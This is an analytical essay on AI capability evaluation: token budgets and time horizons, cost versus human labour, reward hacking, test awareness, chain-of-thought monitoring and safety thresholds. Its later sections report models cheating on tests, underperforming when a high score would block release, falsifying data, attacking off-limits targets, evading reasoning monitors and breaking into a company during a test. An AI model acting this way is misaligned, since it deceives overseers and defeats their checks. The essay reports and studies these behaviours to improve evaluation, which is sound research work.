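AISI found a milder version of this effect in real data. In July 2026, it reported that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the 80% time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

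This seems to conflict with AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports the July doubling times at both limits, which makes it possible to separate two changes.

| Estimate | Token limit | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.5 million | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months, or about 143 days |
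| July 2026 | 2.5 million | Past year | 67 to 91 days |
| July 2026 | 50 million | Past year | 40 to 50 days |

The first two rows have the same limit, so the token budget cannot explain the difference between them. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of models. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate before it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the old trend predicted. Only the last two rows show the effect of the budget, because they cover the same period at different limits. In both comparisons, the measured trend in the later row is somewhat less than twice as fast.

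The July figures also imply that the horizons at the two token limits, which now differ sevenfold, were about equal a year earlier. This assumes that the horizon at the lower limit doubled every 79 days, the middle of the range, and that the trend at the higher limit was 60% steeper. Equal horizons would fit AISI's view that large budgets rarely mattered before November 2025, yet o3 and other 2025 models were still solving more tasks at 50 million tokens. Both can be true because an 80% horizon depends mostly on tasks that a model solves reliably, and the older models' extra successes may have come on tasks they solved only occasionally.

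The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also wrote in May that success rates without the 2.5-million limit were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". By July it was using a penalised fit, which keeps an estimate finite by discouraging extreme values. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate can depend largely on the size of the penalty. METR corrected its horizons in March 2026 after a mistake in a similar adjustment, and it now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

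The 2-hour figure is also odd. In May, with the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. Models with these results should have horizons well above 2 hours unless they often fail shorter tasks. AISI's July method may partly explain this. It appears to take the lower-limit results from runs that could continue to 50 million tokens, which can exaggerate the effect of the budget.

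The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study in which the research firm Lyptus Research used METR's method on 291 hacking tasks, with ten professional security experts. The study found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from 2 million to 10 million increased its 50% time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

The choice of tasks can also change the measured speed. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An evaluator who reports a doubling time should therefore give the token limit, the task set and the period covered.

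### How many tokens an hour of human work needs

AISI's power law, based on the cheapest successful run on each task, has an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. This does not match the rough magnitudes AISI also gives, which are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

| Step | Increase in human time | Increase in tokens, exponent 0.7 to 1.0 | Increase in AISI's magnitudes | Exponent they imply |
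|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute to hour | 60 times | 18 to 60 times | about 1,000 times | about 1.7 |
| Hour to 40-hour week | 40 times | 13 to 40 times | about 1,000 times | about 1.9 |

Even if a week counts as all 168 hours, the exponent for the second step is still about 1.3. Loose wording cannot account for the difference. With an exponent of 1, if a 40-hour task uses a billion tokens, a one-minute task would use about 400,000, far more than "thousands".

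One possible cause is the choice of axes. If AISI fitted human time as a power of tokens, an exponent of 0.7 would mean that tokens grow as the 1.4th power of human time. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures the horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, reports a slope of 0.85 from tokens to time. Ten times as many tokens therefore goes with seven times the horizon, but ten times the horizon goes with about 15 times as many tokens. Swapping the axes would not fully close AISI's gap, since its magnitudes imply an exponent higher than 1.4. The magnitudes may instead describe typical runs, whose token use could grow faster than that of the cheapest runs. Finding out which explanation is right requires the underlying paper, which AISI listed as forthcoming in July.

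Evidence from mathematics supports an exponent below 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens that models use per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers on a public set of programming and mathematics problems. It tests a prediction that the exponent would be above 1, meaning that models search less efficiently than people as problems get harder. Most of the exponents were below 1, as was the whole 90% confidence interval for three of the four strongest models. However, the fit includes only problems that a model already solves fairly reliably, so it leaves out the hard problems on which token use might grow fastest.

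The exponent matters when setting a token budget. If successful runs on one-hour tasks need 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task needs about 26 million with an exponent of 0.7 and about a billion with an exponent of 1.7. Only the first is within AISI's 50-million limit.

### RE-Bench and the missing plateau

METR raises the budget until scores level off, which works only if they do level off. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes how METR's staff misjudged this on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours each. They expected the tasks to be far beyond models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the first results showed scores rising with more attempts, they thought the curve would soon bend, and there was a hint of this between 12 and 20 attempts. With more data, the curve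 kept rising.

This curve shows the best score from a set of separate attempts. The score from a single attempt usually levels off as the attempt gets longer. But RE-Bench lets an agent see its score as it works, so a simple scaffold could have one agent make a series of short attempts and submit the best, achieving the same gain as parallel attempts. This would not work on a task with no visible score.

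joelbkr suggests that other benchmarks understate models by giving them too little to spend. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. On PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research, the human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The post defines an adequate budget as one that lets a model continue until its score levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent as much as a person would cost. The second definition is useful when the first cannot be met, as on RE-Bench.

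When scores are noisy, keeping the best of many attempts can mean keeping a lucky one. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and then remeasured the agents' final programs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but they had selected lucky runs, and the new measurements showed no improvement over the starting program.

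### Agents and people on the same budget

A July 2026 METR note compares ways to summarise the ability of an agent whose score keeps rising as it spends more. It starts from two curves, which show the agent's score and a person's score at each level of spending. If the agent's curve flattens early, its score at one fixed budget is enough. The ordinary time horizon compares the agent's results at some fixed budget with what people achieved in a given time, and reduces each result to pass or fail. An agent that gets 90% of the way to the human score on RE-Bench therefore counts the same as one that makes no progress.

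One alternative is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats a person who has the same amount to spend:

max { x : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person scores one point per $100, so s_H(x) = x/100, and an agent scores s_A(x) = √x.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent's score after spending $400 | 20 points |
| What a person would charge for those 20 points | $2,000 |
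| Expenditure horizon, where both curves meet | $10,000 |
| Most money saved by using the agent | $2,500 |

At $400 the agent costs a fifth as much as a person for the same work, and at $10,000 they cost the same. A buyer should stop at $2,500, because after that each further point from the agent costs more than the $100 a person charges. The agent has 50 points by then, which would have cost $5,000 in wages, so the buyer saves $2,500. An agent that beats people at every budget has no expenditure horizon, because the two are never equal.

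METR applied the expenditure-horizon measure to NanoGPT. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. After runs costing more than $10,000, the agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of just over 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. METR's set-up was wasteful, with experiments making up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR argues that a more efficient set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves had become so flat.

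### Whether spending buys the longer horizons

If developers achieve longer horizons mainly by spending more per task, the trend could hit a limit, because buyers will not pay an agent more than a person would charge for the same work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argued in December 2025 that this was happening, noting that the number of tokens models generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years.

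Ord divides the cost of an attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person, which gives an hourly rate for the agent. He reads these rates off a METR chart of time horizon against cost. On logarithmic axes, a constant hourly rate is a line with a slope of 1. Each model's curve is steep at first and then flattens. The model's hourly rate is lowest at the point where the slope is 1, which he calls the sweet spot. His saturation point is where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

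| Worker | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | any | $120 at best |
| Grok 4 | at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | at the start of its plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, or roughly 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. A model also fails half of its attempts at tasks at the edge of its ability. Ord finds that models with longer horizons have higher hourly rates, and concludes that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend.

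He calls this moderate evidence and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers few models, he did not plot cost against release date, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates that were several times too high. A second METR chart, which measured tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, but the same link between horizon and token use.

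Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a run can cost more for two reasons. The agent may be doing a larger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second brings agents closer to being too expensive to use. If a new model does a four-hour task for $40 and its predecessor did a two-hour task for $20, the cost per run has doubled, but the hourly rate is still $10.

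Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. It thinks some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, were exceptions that probably came from spending far more relative to human cost. The distinction is sound, but the post's charts use invented data to illustrate the argument, so it gives no measurements to support the claim about 2025.

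Ord's own figures offer Redwood some support. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and, near the edge of its ability, handled longer tasks at about a third of o3's hourly rate, so hourly costs fell instead of rising. Ord's correlation comes from comparing models across developers, where differences in pricing could matter as much as differences in ability. But two models are too few to settle the question, and both prices may be wrong.

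The cyber results fall between the two positions. In AISI's July comparison, 20 times the token limit gave seven times the horizon, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work rose from about 1.25 million to about 3.6 million. At a constant hourly rate, a sevenfold horizon would have needed only seven times the tokens. The rest of the increase is the kind Ord worries about. On his scale, the average slope was about 0.65 for AISI's frontier models and 0.76 for Lyptus's test of GPT-5.3 Codex. Both slopes are past the sweet spot, where the slope is 1, but far from the saturation point, where it is 0.1.

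Even so, none of the 50-million-token runs that AISI described in March cost more than $60. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a person would cost $1,680 for a 14-hour task, so a model's attempt at such a task costs less than 4% as much. Newer models may cost more per token, but prices would have to rise a great deal to match the human cost. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues similarly found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of an engineer's pay for the same task. That figure includes many short, easy tasks and excludes failed runs, so it does not contradict Ord's high rates for tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

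The human rate in these comparisons is uncertain too. METR's time estimates come from contractors who had never seen the code they were working on. On five real issues from METR's software, Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio held more widely, an experienced maintainer would do a contractor's hour of work for about $7 to $24, and GPT-5's $13 rate on 45-minute tasks would no longer be clearly cheaper.

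## Cheating and test awareness in models trained by reinforcement learning

A time horizon also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) used the same runs to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. A larger token budget does not correct for cheating and may increase it, because a longer run gives the model more time to find a flaw in the test. It also does not correct for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

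### Why training on rewards encourages cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. Researchers often call this reward hacking, because the behavior probably comes from training. During reinforcement learning, a program rewards answers that pass its checks. If the checks have a flaw, an answer that exploits it earns the same reward as a real solution, and training makes both more likely.

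Under the group-comparison rule that DeepSeek used, a successful exploit is reinforced most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do. Suppose 15 of 16 answers fail and one passes by fooling the checker. That answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.87, which is more than twice the advantage each passing answer would have if four of the 16 passed.

Models receive no reward for their scores on outside evaluations, yet some cheat on them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains this cheating as a habit carried over from training, because METR's tests probably resemble the training environments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes some supporting evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. When o3's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded, the model favoured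 the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

However, OpenAI observed very little successful cheating in the stretch of o3's training that it studied most closely. Either a small amount of rewarded cheating is enough to teach a model to cheat, or OpenAI missed some of it. Other training methods can also lead to cheating. Rogero cites an X-ray model, trained on labelled examples, that learned to identify scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases instead of recognising pneumonia.

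Misunderstanding the task does not explain much of o3's cheating. METR described one of o3's cheating plans to it and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. Instructions did not help either. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 when asked not to cheat, 14 when asked not to reward hack, and 19 when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Differences this small could be chance. METR knew of only one similar case among the people who did its tasks, even though it paid them more for better scores.

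It is unclear whether cheating increases with ability. Rogero found two studies in which stronger models cheated more, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other, and a third in which stronger models cheated less. OpenAI's newest results are encouraging. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added an easier, off-limits target to very hard hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Astra solved the real challenge in 1.3% of runs.

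AISI's tests of Astra, reported in the same card, were less reassuring. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI stated more explicitly that internet access was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500. Wording that hardly affected o3 made a large difference to Astra, although the two tests are very different.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

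METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
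| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who gets nothing useful from a program that only fools its tests. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model can cheat on a task it could have done honestly.

Excluding the cheating runs assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in its honest runs on similar tasks. That is doubtful because Rogero reports evidence that models cheat more when a task is hard or an easier path is blocked. Excluding those runs would therefore remove the hardest cases, much as timeouts did in ARC Prize's test of o3. The exclusion also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

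Counting cheating as success assumes that beating the scorer takes the same ability as doing the task. Finding a hidden test may take skill, but a different one. The resulting figure is also far above 16 hours, the most METR trusts its tasks to measure.

An invented example shows why the rules lead to such different horizons. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 30 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 40 involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (30 of 60) if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. In METR's logistic formula with β = 1, the 50% horizon implied by a success rate p on these tasks is

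h = 16 · p / (1 − p)

which gives 6.9, 16 and 37 hours. A difference of 40 points in the score has become a fivefold difference in the horizon.

The cheating runs are best treated as missing observations, like runs cut off by a token limit. In the example, the model's honest success rate is between 30% and 70% if METR's reviewers would have caught every cheating run, which they probably would not have. In 2025, METR searched the same set of runs by an older Claude model for cheating in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. The two searches found five cheating runs in total, but only two of them showed up in both. An undetected cheating run counts as a success under all three rules, so even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high.

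METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Cheating damages one of the six parts of a test, the scoring. Even if the tasks and the budget are sound, a pass no longer shows that the model did the work. The error also affects anything the evaluator calculates from the score. Pass@k counts a single successful exploit as a solved problem. On a capability curve, a run that cheats successfully at 5 million tokens counts as a success at every larger budget, so the curve can rise because the model has had more time to find exploits.

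Cheating can also inflate scores on public benchmarks. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Some of those runs might have succeeded without retrieval, so subtracting them all could understate Opus 4.8's ability.

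Evaluators can repair a flawed task and run it again, which is better than choosing among the three rules. But each repair covers only the flaws evaluators know about, and Rogero describes agents that looked for a way around a block that Alibaba's Qwen team had added.

### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that during one part of o3's training, the model became much more likely to mention that it was being tested. They gave early and late versions of the model scenarios that test whether it will deceive people or break rules, for example by falsifying a log. They measured how often its written reasoning described the scenario as an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The share rose from 2% to 20.6%.

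This part of o3's training used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, came before any safety training, and did not include alignment scenarios. OpenAI published a closer analysis in March 2026. Longer reasoning does not seem to have caused the increase in reasoning about oversight, because in at least one scenario the model reasoned more about oversight without writing more overall. When asked directly whether a transcript was a test, the model did not become significantly more accurate with training. Training therefore seems to have made o3 more inclined to bring up the subject, not better at recognising tests.

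On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. But a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Reinforcement learning could plausibly encourage this, because a model that works out the grading criteria tends to earn more reward.

Test awareness matters if it changes behaviour. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that covert rule-breaking increased when researchers removed statements about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such statements. However, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had small effects at most.

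Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the conclusions an evaluator can draw from a test. If a model told the truth because it recognised the test, the score may be correct, but it is weak evidence that the model will tell the truth to a customer. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that tries harder when tested still shows what it can do, unless it has a reason to do badly. In one of the scenarios, which tests for deliberate underperformance, o3 learned that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. The share of samples with misaligned behaviour was 1.7% at the end of the reinforcement learning described above and 10.8% in the released model.

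### Newer figures and unspoken awareness

The latest figures, for GPT-6 Astra, are higher. Apollo tested it in six scenarios, and OpenAI used a simulated computer environment to replay 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff.

| Test | Model and setting | Samples that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and OpenAI, 2025 | o3, early in the training run | 2% |
| Apollo and OpenAI, 2025 | o3, late in the training run | 20.6% |
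| Apollo, 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 27.7% |
| Apollo, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, extra high effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The three sets of tests differ, so only rows from the same set are comparable. At the higher effort setting, Astra mentioned more often that it was being tested. More inference compute may therefore make the problem worse, although longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to mention testing.

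Astra behaved much better than Sol in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra's test awareness was high and testing lasted only three days. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness by excluding every case in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set.

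That correction works only if models mention every test they recognise. As Hobbhahn points out, when 20% of samples mention a test, evaluators have to ask how far they can trust the other 80%. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked the models about an interaction afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who only read the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining. However, asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.

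A low rate of expressed test awareness can therefore mean either that a model is unaware of being tested or that it doesn't mention it. Both explanations fit the results in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where six open-weight models showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their outputs on a set of honesty tests. They also fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo found mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This finding is hard to assess because OpenAI's Astra card states that Apollo did not have access to Sol's chain of thought.

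Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect unspoken test awareness from a model's internal activity. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol as a label to check three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and none consistently did better than chance. The label is imperfect. The model added the symbol to 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, but to only 5.0% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark, so the symbol seems to mark mostly questions that look like an exam. Even so, obvious exam questions should have been an easy case for the detection methods.

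### Reasoning text as evidence

Evaluators could often tell from a model's reasoning, but not from its score, whether a suspicious result came from a clever solution, an honest mistake or a deliberate exploit. In 2025, METR built a classifier to look for reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring chains of thought and 10 others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the flagged ones contained plans to cheat, and these plans closely matched what o3 had written in its visible output. The finding about o3's evaluation awareness depended even more on access to the reasoning, because it was measured by what the model wrote there.

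Evaluators can easily lose this evidence if a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors had already called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. The monitor is usually another language model that looks for misbehaviour in the record of a run. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that leaves out evidence the monitor needs, and much of the gap to Sol closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading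 monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks it can do with little or no written reasoning. That range is growing, however, and OpenAI cites AISI's tests as a sign that the time horizon without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold.

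OpenAI does not know why Astra is better at controlling its reasoning. It is fairly confident that the architecture is not the cause, and that it did not directly reward or penalise the chain of thought to any significant extent. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune that their main worry was that other companies might follow this precedent and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

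In June, METR warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra partly fits that description, since it cheated less than Sol in OpenAI's tests and its reasoning reveals less. Most of the evidence that Astra can avoid detection comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, and monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Astra's lower cheating rate may well be a real improvement, but outside evaluators now have less evidence to check this with.

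## Safety thresholds and compute rules

Test scores matter most when a developer is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In 2023, METR proposed that companies set out in advance how they would make that decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR) lists twelve developers that have done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### How a score becomes a decision

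OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no precedent. In hacking, a model can reach High by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

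Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies for a dangerous ability. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can declare the threshold crossed or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. If the scores stay below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend nothing further. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

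OpenAI followed this process with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first model at that level.

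OpenAI acted here before it had proof, as a safety rule should require. But developers take this kind of precaution only once a score is high enough to worry someone, and a model whose tests stopped too early may never score that high.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

Suppose a test has a danger score T, a model scores S after spending a budget B, and its score rises by g points for every tenfold increase in spending. If the trend continues, the model reaches the danger score at a budget of

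B* = B · 10^((T − S)/g)

The table uses invented figures for a model that scores 35% with a budget of $100 on a test whose danger score is 50%.

| Points gained per tenfold increase | Budget at which the model reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | about $560 |
| 10 | about $3,200 |
| 5 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $100 million billion |

All four models look equally safe at $100. Almost anyone could afford to bring the first to the threshold, but the last will never reach it in practice. McFadyen and colleagues measured slopes that cover most of this range, from 1 point per tenfold increase on SWE-Bench Pro to nearly 12 on FrontierMath.

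This makes it hard to apply a rule that depends on how far a model is from a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. An evaluator can infer little about that distance from a 15-point gap without also knowing the slope, which cannot be measured from one score at one budget.

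### Brown's case

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, made the broadest version of this argument in 2026. In *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford course, he calls safety evaluations "broken" because developers typically run them for less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million.

The slides do not specify whether the $100 is per attempt or per task. If it is per attempt, the claim also holds for AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs, which cost about $10 on average. Going from $100 to $10 million takes five tenfold increases, so a model that gains 10 points with each would gain 50 points if that rate held.

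A state could also spend $10 million on a million short attempts at $10 each. If one in a thousand succeeded, the state would have about a thousand successes, while an evaluator who made ten attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing none.

Brown's second argument concerns comparisons between models. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he recalls that people were sceptical of GPT-5.5 for a few hours after its release because the published table put it only a few points ahead of GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks. He says that GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer at maximum settings, so it had used more compute than GPT-5.5 in that comparison. With equal amounts of thinking, Brown says, GPT-5.5 is a substantial improvement.

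In an invented example, an older model scores 60% using 10 million tokens per task, and a newer one scores 62% using 2 million. If the newer model gains 8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, it would score nearly 68% with 10 million, and its lead would grow from 2 points to almost 8. Brown gives no figures when he describes the gap between the real models, and he works for the company that sells them. His account is plausible, though, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens per solution on four of six benchmarks.

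Comparing models at unequal compute budgets can mislead a safety team as well as a buyer. OpenAI applies its framework to minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and such a comparison can hide that gain.

The usual answer to Brown is to let both models run until their scores stop rising. He replies that this now takes too long, because well-scaffolded models can keep making progress on some benchmarks for weeks. Finding out what a model can do after a month requires running it for a month, and OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. Brown concludes that nobody knows the limit of what any current model can do.

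Brown's example is a geometry problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in 2026 at what he calls a "dirt cheap" cost. People outside the company then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, by asking it to list possible approaches and telling it to pursue a promising one. Brown guesses that a general scaffold that tried every approach would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000, and that nobody had tried. The example shows that GPT-5.5 could produce the argument, but it is weaker than it looks because people knew by then that the conjecture was false, which greatly narrows the search.

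Brown does not think compute solves everything. A model that has not learned Abraham Lincoln's date of birth will not work it out in a week. Extra time also did not help when he asked a model to devise a better poker algorithm than the published ones, although the model had made his own code about a thousand times faster.

### Projecting beyond the test

Brown proposes that evaluators measure the curve up to a budget they can afford and extrapolate the rest. He acknowledges that there has been little research on how to do this. His proposal also assumes that scores rise smoothly, as they did in AISI's tests up to 100 million tokens.

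Projecting results to larger token budgets works better for some measures than for others. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, an evaluator who counted only finished attacks and stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded only zeros and had no trend to project. The number of steps completed did rise with the budget, so evaluators who want to project need tasks that give partial credit. Projections can also be too high because a model may stop improving, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the same network before it reached 100 million tokens.

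Higher test budgets would also face practical obstacles. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, that the compute for large tests is becoming too expensive, and that several testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges, at 50 million tokens each, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. Under a hypothetical cap of 2 million tokens a minute, the runs could take about six days.

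A larger test budget gives a capable model more time to find a way out of the test, so a developer that raises its budgets also needs stronger containment. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026.

### What the frameworks say about budgets

Brown says that most safety frameworks do not state the budget at which developers should test. The part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* on measuring abilities, for example, specifies no amount of tokens, money or time.

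OpenAI says its tests should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model, using the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound because people will find better methods later. An evaluator could derive a compute budget from the adversary in the threat model. If that adversary is a state, the evaluator would need to test at a state's budget, or at least project results to it.

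OpenAI sells "pro" versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which run the same underlying model with extra parallel compute. These versions are a test of how OpenAI applies the rule about settings. For GPT-5, it judged that its safety results for the ordinary thinking model were strong proxies for the pro version, and it did not repeat those evaluations with the parallel setting.

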